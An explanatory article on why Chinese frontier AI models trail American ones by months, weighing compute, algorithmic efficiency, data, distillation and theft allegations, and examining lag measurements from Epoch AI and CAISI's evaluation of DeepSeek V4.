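# Why Chinese AI trails American AI: compute, algorithms, data and the evidence of theft

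## The inputs to a frontier model and the events behind the dispute

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks with little supervision. American companies have built the most capable ones, called frontier models, at almost every point since 2022. Chinese companies have matched them some months later with far less computing power. They have less partly because US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Specialists disagree about what causes the lag, and at least as much about what keeps it short. Nearly every explanation concerns one of three inputs (computing power, methods, data) or how knowledge gets from one company to another.

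Three American labs lead AI development. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini. All three keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access over the internet.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM) and MiniMax are younger firms that depend on their models for income. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, are large internet groups with other income. Investors treat the two kinds of company differently. When Moonshot released a strong new model in July 2026, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% within days and MiniMax's fell 17.1%, while Alibaba's fell 0.7%, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets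 to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, cautions that other news was also moving markets in those days. Most of these labs publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

### From an architecture to finished weights

A model starts as an architecture, the design of a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and training gradually adjusts them. The result is a file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run the model. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

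Nearly all leading models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the model weigh which parts of the preceding text matter for what comes next. In the original design, the compute attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, so a better architecture can save a great deal of it. One common way to save compute is the mixture of experts, which divides a layer into many small sub-networks and sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which only 104 billion act on any one token. Another way is to compress the information that attention looks up. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that, with a million tokens of text in view, DeepSeek's larger V4 model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor,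 although more of its weights are active.

Pre-training comes next, and it usually takes most of the compute. The model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next token, then an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. As a rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 49 billion active weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

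The results of all those operations depend on the training text. DeepSeek's staff filtered out machine-generated and templated web pages and favored long documents such as scientific papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually complete account of a training effort, describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. The team chose its mixture of sources by predicting the test scores a full-size run would achieve, because trying several mixtures at that size would be too expensive.

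Much of the method in pre-training is practical know-how rather than new architecture. During DeepSeek's V4 training runs, the error rate sometimes jumped suddenly, and restarting from an earlier point did not stop the jumps from coming back. The engineers found two remedies that worked: choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, and capping certain values inside the network. They published both but acknowledged that they do not fully understand why they help. A lab that had never trained at this scale might not know it needed them.

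Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts and receives a reward for the good ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or on a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). For tasks with many steps, labs build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with automatic scoring. The Abu Dhabi team trained five separate versions of its largest model this way, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merged their weights into one model.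 The merge took a few minutes. A final round of worked examples fixed the remaining weaknesses. Post-training for that model took 13.3 days in all.

The data for this stage consists of demonstrations, human judgements and tasks with dependable graders. Somebody has to write or generate all of it, and even labs that give away their weights rarely release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes post-training as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour, though synthetic data is reducing the labour. According to the report, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, when a model works through a problem at length before answering. A lab can therefore run short of chips even after training has ended. According to Taboga, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions in July 2026 because demand for K3 exceeded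 its capacity to serve the model.

### Effective compute

Better methods and more chips can, up to a point, replace each other, and researchers put them on a single scale. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a method yields per unit of compute, or "performance per FLOP" in the wording of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Multiplied by the compute itself it gives effective compute:

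effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy by the research institute Epoch AI, measures efficiency in effective operations per raw operation. An efficiency of 2 means that one operation achieves as much as two did with the older baseline methods.

Suppose an American lab trains a model with 100 units of compute at an efficiency of 1. A Chinese lab has only 40 units, but its methods are 2.5 times as efficient, so its effective compute is also 100 (40 × 2.5). That efficiency figure is realistic. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. But this is a gain over Moonshot's own previous model. If the American lab improved its methods by the same factor in the same year, the Chinese lab would still have only 40% as much effective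 compute.

A lab's effective compute is its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so a method that two labs both know gives neither an advantage. Open publication therefore helps a lab with few chips keep up in methods, but to offset its shortage of chips it needs methods its rival lacks. A lab that adopts methods late also falls behind, by an amount that depends on how fast methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of roughly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models that reached the same capability with less compute and finds a median improvement of around tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 400, though the researchers consider this result quite unreliable. A lab whose methods are twelve months old would need three times its rival's chips to stay level at the first rate,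 and ten times as many at the second.

The formula is a simplification, and Epoch AI treats it as one. It gives each method a single multiplier, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate that a method's benefit can depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over a decade. The new experiments suggest that the gain could be as low as 20-fold for very small runs of about 10¹⁶ operations. Most of the measured gain at larger scales came from the switch to the transformer. A lab with fewer chips might therefore get less out of the same idea, although two labs that both train very large models differ in scale far less than the smallest and largest runs in that comparison.

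Data quality has no term of its own either. Two labs with equal chips and the same algorithms will produce different models if one has better text or better graded tasks. An outsider who sees only the compute and the test scores will probably attribute the difference to algorithms.

If physical compute means only the final training run, the formula also omits the compute used for experiments. Labs find efficient methods by training many smaller models first. The best-known figure in the debate is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training R1's base model, and Taboga points out that it excludes prior research and trial runs. The two factors are therefore less independent than the formula implies, because a lab that is short of chips runs fewer experiments and may end up with worse methods.

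### Four routes from one lab to another

Published papers are the oldest route, and it is lawful to read a paper and use its ideas unless a patent covers them. DeepSeek built V4 on Google's transformer and on Muon, an optimiser that other researchers had published, and its engineers credit OpenAI for one of the two stability remedies. Ideas also flow out of China. The Abu Dhabi team took its mixture-of-experts design from DeepSeek and the layer dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen. Papers mostly pass on algorithms, and only those that a lab has chosen to describe.

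Anyone who downloads released weights gets a finished model and the benefit of the compute used to train it. They can run the model, study its architecture and train it further, but as Taboga notes, the release need not include the training data, the source code or the full development process. Using the weights is lawful within the terms of the licence. The Kimi K3 licence, which Willison quotes, requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

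Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, made the final V4 by training a single model to imitate a set of specialist models it had already trained. The dispute concerns distillation from a competitor's model. A developer sends that model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and uses them as training data. The developer never sees the competitor's weights or training code.

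American labs' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, so a Chinese lab that does so, or that gets around a ban on access from China, is in breach of contract. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from America's NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation a legitimate technique and objects to unauthorised access and to breaches of those terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in July 2026, warning of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, and Beijing called the accusations baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Calling distillation from a rival "theft" assumes that it violates trade-secret law, which is a separate question from whether it breaches a contract.

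Theft in the ordinary sense happens when an employee or an intruder copies weights or secret methods without permission. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime, with harsher penalties when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, and breaking into a company's computers is a separate crime. A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model without paying for a training run. Stolen methods would make every later run more efficient, but the thief would still need chips and data.

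Smuggled chips are often listed among the same grievances, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Smuggling breaks export controls and adds physical compute, but it doesn't transfer knowledge from one lab to another.

### Turning points

Five events come up again and again in the argument:

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made large language models familiar to the general public.
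- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that revealed a much narrower gap than many had expected, in the judgement of JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).
- April 2026: DeepSeek released V4, which its own engineers placed about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning.
- July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close enough to the frontier for Axios to declare America's commanding lead gone, although Moonshot AI itself ranked the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
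- September 2026: NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot among them, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

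## The main explanations and who holds them

People who argue about Chinese AI are often answering two different questions. One is why Chinese models trail American ones at all, and the other is why they trail by only months when their makers have so much less compute. Someone who answers "chips" and someone who answers "copying" may agree, because a shortage of chips can cause a lag that copying then shortens. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, holds roughly this view. Testifying to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) attributed the lag to chips and capital, and said that efficient models, smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation, among other things, had kept it short.

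An explanation of why Chinese AI lags has to identify something that American labs have and Chinese labs lack. The lag is also short, and explaining that means finding something that reaches China from America or something that Chinese labs do better.

### Why Chinese models are behind

Compute is the most common explanation, and some of its firmest supporters run Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He apparently went further two years later, at a meeting with investors. According to leaked minutes reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing resources. The minutes put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months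 behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their compute. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes.

The later version is about money as well as chips. According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute. Chan also counts capital as a separate constraint. If this is right, lifting the export controls would remove only part of the shortage.

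At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, described how the compute shortage limits Chinese AI research. He guessed that American compute was ten to a hundred times China's, and said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research for the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its chips to serve existing customers (transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years, he said 20% and called that very optimistic.

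Commentators often quote Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (now Z.ai), alongside Lin, but Tang's remarks were not about chips. He told the same summit that the gap might be widening, and that China's success with open models makes it look stronger than it is because American labs keep most of their models closed. He also conceded a gap in research by company labs.

The fullest argument for compute comes from Anthropic, an American competitor of the Chinese labs. Its *2028* (2026) starts from the premise that capability has risen with compute for more than a decade and that most of the gains came from using more of it. Better methods can't make up for a shortage of compute, because finding them takes compute too. Anthropic argues that export controls and weak domestic chipmaking keep Chinese labs short of chips, so they fall behind in the size of their training runs and then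 in their methods. The American advantage should compound as AI models take over more of the research.

China has many good engineers, but AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that extra talent helps little without more compute. Its thought experiment models a lab whose pool of researchers grows a thousandfold, all of them as good as the best in the field, while its compute stays the same. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to queue for chips to test their ideas. By this reasoning, even two to four times as much talent as America would make little difference to China. This result comes from a model and depends on how much one assumes limited compute slows research.

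Some of Liang's own remarks suggest a looser link between compute and algorithmic progress. DeepSeek's best-known architectural idea, a way of compressing the information that attention looks up, began as one young researcher's personal interest. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation, he says that exploratory research uses very few chips and mostly needs ideas. If that holds for the methods that matter most, a lab with few chips can keep up on methods even while it falls behind in scale.

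The second explanation is that American labs know things they have not published. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", part of *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. Labs used to publish these improvements, which is why open models were fairly good, but by 2024 nearly all frontier progress was happening inside leading labs that had stopped publishing. At his rate, keeping secrets well for two years would be worth ten times as much compute, and for four years a hundred times. He guessed that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, so the secrets would soon matter more than the chips. He also expected labs to run out of text to train on, after which a lab without the next training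 method would be stuck, however many chips it had.

He also argued that the labs guard these secrets badly. Thousands of people knew the important ones, the labs did little vetting, and a Chinese company could always try to hire someone who knew them all. He thought leaks were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. His argument therefore predicts a lag of years if the labs keep their secrets and a short one if the secrets leak, so a short lag in 2026 doesn't refute it. Testing it would require finding out how Chinese labs got their methods.

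AI Futures Project agrees that secrets leak but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It says that all labs, including American ones, pick up each other's methods by reading papers, hiring people and talking to each other's models. It concludes that no large gap in methods can last, so compute determines who leads.

In his 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs might need twice the compute for the same result because their model structure and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. That makes four times the compute in total, without counting any shortage of chips. This was a rough guess by one well-informed person, and DeepSeek has published many improvements since.

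The third explanation is data, which accounted for half of that handicap. Its supporters argue largely by elimination that, because architectures are public and training data mostly isn't, an American lead that has lasted this long must come from the data. But labs also keep their training recipes secret, and American labs have more chips, so the lead could come from at least three sources, namely data, training recipes and chips.

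In the translated transcript, Liang says the gap lies mainly in high-quality annotation, meaning material that skilled people write or judge. He says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it and that Chinese labs had taken it up seriously only in the previous half-year. He expected them to be doing it fairly well within another year, at a pace that neither money nor chips would limit. This is hard to reconcile with the minutes from the same meeting, in which computing resources explain the whole gap, and even with his earlier answer in the transcript that DeepSeek can't afford annotation on the American scale. The recording is unconfirmed and the transcript is a translation, so it isn't clear how far the exact wording can be relied on.

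At the January summit, Tang gave an example of better training material improving a model. When Zhipu released GLM-4.5, users asked it to write a complete version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, and the results were full of bugs. Zhipu collected many programming environments and trained the model in them with automatically checked rewards. Tang said its scores on software tasks then became very good. Zhipu left the architecture unchanged, but the improvement required extra compute as well as better training material.

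Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, listed chipmaking and a weak business market as constraints at the summit, but thought attitudes mattered more. He said Chinese labs work out how to do something within months once somebody has shown it is possible, but fewer people will take on a problem like long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Liang made a similar argument in 2024, when he said the real gap was between originality and imitation. More chips alone would not close that gap, but a shortage of them may contribute to it, because a lab like Lin's, which spends most of its compute on customers, has little left for risky research.

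### Why they are not further behind

Scarcity may have made Chinese labs efficient. Lin told the summit that rich labs waste chips on useless training runs, while poor ones have to design algorithms and infrastructure together. Chan's testimony lists some of the results, including heavy use of mixtures of experts, forms of attention from DeepSeek and Moonshot that need less compute, and several labs' aggressive quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Chan judges in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute.

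But Chinese labs publish the methods behind most of these savings, so American labs can use them too. Liang answers in the transcript that American labs never had to economize and so never learned to. Chan's testimony only partly supports him, because American labs and chipmakers are also pushing toward lower-precision numbers, though efficiency is less central to their work.

China also has many AI labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, among them the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If one lab falters, another is nearly as good. Liang told his investors that having so many labs was wasteful, because every company was doing the same work while America concentrated its resources in three. Both can be right, since with many labs trying, the best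 Chinese model at any moment is likely to be good, even if each lab is weaker than it would be with the other labs' chips.

Another explanation is open publication, which gave all these labs their starting point. In 2024 Liang said that technology has no secrets but that copying it takes time and money, and that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. Publication also lets Chinese labs learn from each other. Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to Chan. Some ideas also move from China to the US. ChinaTalk mentions a former OpenAI employee who used the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper for his own models. This explanation works very well for the years up to about 2023. For later years it depends on whether American labs are withholding anything important, which Aschenbrenner and AI Futures Project disagree about.

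US officials emphasize the distillation of American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI go furthest, calling it the core of Chinese developers' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. But according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he also warned they may appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, distillation makes the lag look shorter than it is.

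Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, testified at the same hearing as Chan. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) treats the consistency of China's lag as evidence of distillation. He observes that the best Chinese models are consistently a few months behind the best American ones. He says independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a regular lag, whereas distillation naturally would, because a developer can't train on a model's answers until the model is out. He also accuses China of stealing trade secrets and trying to steal weights. But he grants that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs.

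Stealing weights would produce a different lag from distillation, because a thief could run the American model immediately. A steady delay of several months is therefore mild evidence that Chinese labs are not releasing stolen models as their own. But it isn't evidence against the theft of methods, which a lab would still have to build into a new training run, or against a government secretly keeping a stolen model for itself.

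### What each explanation predicts

Mahmood's argument would be a strong one if only distillation produced a steady lag, but compute can produce one too. Suppose that the leading American lab's effective compute grows by a factor G every year, and that a Chinese lab always has one Rth as much. The Chinese lab then reaches any given American level after a fixed delay:

lag in years = log R ÷ log G

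If R is 20, the ratio in the leaked minutes, the growth rate G is 10, and the two labs' methods are equally efficient, the lag is 1.3 years, or about 16 months, for every model, even without distillation. That falls within the 12 to 18 months in the minutes, but the growth rate is only an assumption and the match may be a coincidence. If R were 2, the lag would be under four months. Imitation of the kind Yao describes would also produce a steady lag, since Chinese labs would need about the same few months each time to reproduce what others had shown to be possible. The regular pattern therefore shows that Chinese labs are following, but not how they do it.

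The formula also explains why people who attribute the lag to compute can still expect it to be short. AI Futures Project forecast a lag of three to six months through 2028. It assumed that China would pool its chips in one national project while America's remained scattered, leaving the leading American project with only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese one. Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stops both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about eleven times China's compute. With G at 10, an elevenfold advantage between the leading labs would produce a lead of about a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. Any longer lead would have to come from stopping distillation or from compounding.

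To tell the explanations apart, one has to look at what happens when a single input changes.

| Explanation | If it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The lag grows when the chip gap grows and shrinks when Chinese labs get more chips | The chip gap widens for years and the lag stays put |
| Unpublished methods | American models do better at equal compute, increasingly so while the secrets hold | Chinese labs independently get as much from each chip |
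| Data and human feedback | Chinese models are weakest where experts must write or judge the training material | The weakness remains after Chinese labs have built such material |
| Caution about unproven ideas | Chinese labs fall back whenever an American lab opens a new line of research | A Chinese lab opens one itself and leads in it |
| Engineering under scarcity | Chinese models need less compute than American models of the same date and ability | American models are just as cheap to train |
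| Open publication | The lag grows as American labs publish less | American labs go silent and the lag doesn't change |
| Distillation | Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar tests, and lose ground when American labs block their access | Blocking access makes no difference |
| Theft of methods or weights | Unpublished details of American models turn up in Chinese ones | Chinese labs can document how they arrived at the same details |

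Restricted releases are a good test of how much distillation helps Chinese labs keep up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so outsiders could not easily collect its answers. If Chinese labs match such a model as quickly as they matched public ones, distillation can't be the main reason the lag is short. If they take much longer, Mahmood's case gets stronger, although a larger chip gap could also explain the delay.

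Most of the explanations can be true together. Anthropic combines compute with distillation, and so does Chan, who gives Chinese engineers more credit. The data and distillation explanations are especially compatible, because distillation uses another model's answers as training data. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese labs from building their own data pipelines. A lab that took the shortcut would look close to the frontier but would be in a weak position if it lost access to the other model.

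Some of these claims conflict. The American agencies and Chan disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress, since it can't be both the core of that progress and a partial factor. Aschenbrenner expects a lab that guards its methods to pull years ahead, while AI Futures Project thinks no lab can guard them that well. Liang says in the transcript that annotation sets the pace and chips don't limit it, but in the minutes he says compute is behind every difference.

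### Who gains from which answer

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Chinese companies that give theirs away. It asks for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese rivals, and for a law making clear that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal. Both requests follow from its explanation of the lag. As the target, it also has evidence that outsiders lack, because it can see who is querying its models.

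As the head of DeepSeek, Liang has reasons to blame chips. Doing so clears his own staff, and he was speaking to investors in a funding round, where attributing the gap to a lack of resources gives them a reason to provide more. His account also leaves out distillation, which Chinese executives have little reason to mention. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he works closely with Huawei, and he told the investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The same account says he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the leaked remarks are genuine.

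The remarks from January deserve more trust because the speakers risked hurting their own companies by making them. Zhipu had just gone public when its founder said that the gap might be growing. Before giving his 20% estimate, Lin observed that people aren't supposed to be discouraging on such an occasion. The speakers may have hoped for help from Beijing, and Tang did suggest that the government could give researchers more room for risky work, but talking down their own products in public would be a risky way to ask for it.

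Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had taken 41% by 2025, according to Chan's testimony. Nvidia therefore benefits if lawmakers conclude that export controls only lead Chinese engineers to do without American chips. Huawei, by contrast, benefits from the controls because they keep out its strongest competitor. Chan, who doesn't sell chips, thinks the controls have slowed Chinese labs in the near term but may speed up the growth of China's chip industry in the long run.

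When Aschenbrenner's thesis appeared, Lawfare noted that he was raising an investment fund on the strength of it. Mahmood's institute backs President Trump's AI agenda, and his testimony calls for new government offices to carry it out. The agencies and the White House have intelligence that outsiders can't check, and they published their accusations while Congress was considering a sanctions bill. According to Just Security, the bill would set up a public list of the companies responsible. On the Chinese side, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's open models. Anthropic says that the people in China who call export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy.

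### Where the views part

Leaving motives aside, the disagreements come down to questions of fact:

- How long is the lag, has it really been steady, and do public tests make Chinese models look closer than they are?
- How much compute does each leading lab have, including smuggled chips and chips it rents abroad, and how much of that is free for research?
- Do Chinese models need less compute than American models of the same date and ability?
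- Can a lab with few chips discover the methods that matter, or does discovery itself take large experiments?
- How much of what American labs know is still unpublished, and how long do others take to rediscover it?
- Are Chinese models weakest where training depends on expert judgement, and is that weakness shrinking?
- How much capability does distillation add, and what happens to a lab that loses access to American models?
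- Has anyone stolen the weights or secret methods of a frontier model, and did a Chinese lab use them?

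## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Working out a lag in months takes a common scale of capability and a list of release dates. Take the best Chinese model available on a given day, find the date when an American model first went past its score, and count the time since:

lag = today's date − date American models first passed the best Chinese score

Epoch AI measures the gap for every day since 2023 using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. In data running to December 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

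A lag computed this way grows by a day each day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, then drops all at once, so the figure depends on when it is measured. The scores Epoch AI used in a later analysis, as they stood on 1 September 2026, show this. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6 points. American models had passed that level the previous December, so the lag was seven months. The next day, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in early March with 158.6, so the lag fell to under four and a half months. By 1 September, it had grown back to nearly six months because no Chinese lab had beaten K3.

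The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the best American models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining five points takes a little over four months, about as long as the lag itself. Revisions to the scores also change the estimated lag. By Epoch's rule, the September 2026 scores put the lag at only five weeks when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, compared with a minimum of four months in the earlier data.

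Even the conversion from points to months is imprecise. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, from any country, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. But at 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months.

### Gaps given as percentages

Some of the most quoted figures measure differences in score rather than lags in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 at 2.7%, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464.

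As with chess ratings, only the differences between Arena ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction, but it would cut the percentage gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. The 39-point difference means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, so the two models were close to interchangeable for everyday questions. The ratings are weak evidence about long or difficult tasks, which few Arena users submit.

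Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, also measures the gap as a percentage. It put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, again the lowest on record. A percentage gap on a test depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If both models get nearly everything right, the gap will be small even if they would be far apart on a harder test.

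### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger V4 model. CAISI (2026) concluded on 1 May that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation is the most detailed public attempt to measure how far a single Chinese model lags.

CAISI borrowed its statistical method from school examinations. Each model is a student with an ability θ, each task is an exam question with a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

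p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a more able model has better odds than a less able one by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the results of many models, then puts ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

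OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. Two models can look alike on easy tests and still perform very differently on hard ones. On a task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds more than 99% of the time. On one that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time.

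To convert the gap from points into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 most resembled. This was GPT-5, released about eight months before V4.

The evaluation used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five domains, and two of the nine were not public:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
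| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (non-public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
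| All | Fitted score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests but scores about 200 points lower overall, partly because CAISI weights each domain equally. The single cyber test, on which V4 did badly, therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. A different but equally defensible weighting would have produced a shorter lag. CAISI also assumes that one number can describe a system's ability. This assumption fits V4 poorly, because V4 is level with the frontier of early 2026 in competition mathematics but well behind it in porting software.

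DeepSeek's own results, from tests it chose, suggest a much smaller gap. By CAISI's reading, they would put V4 level with two American models that were then about two months old, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's engineers gave a wider estimate, putting V4 three to six months behind in reasoning.

CAISI's figure is open to criticism because outsiders can't inspect the non-public tests, and because CAISI chose the suite and belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks on the basis of results. That rules out dropping the tests on which V4 did well, but CAISI could still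 have chosen, beforehand and in good faith, tests of the things American labs care about most.

However, keeping some tests private stops developers from training on the questions, whether deliberately or because the questions have leaked into their data. The result also doesn't depend on secrecy alone. An independent foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2, and V4 scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on the cyber test, which is public. CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. An agency that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad would be unlikely to publish that.

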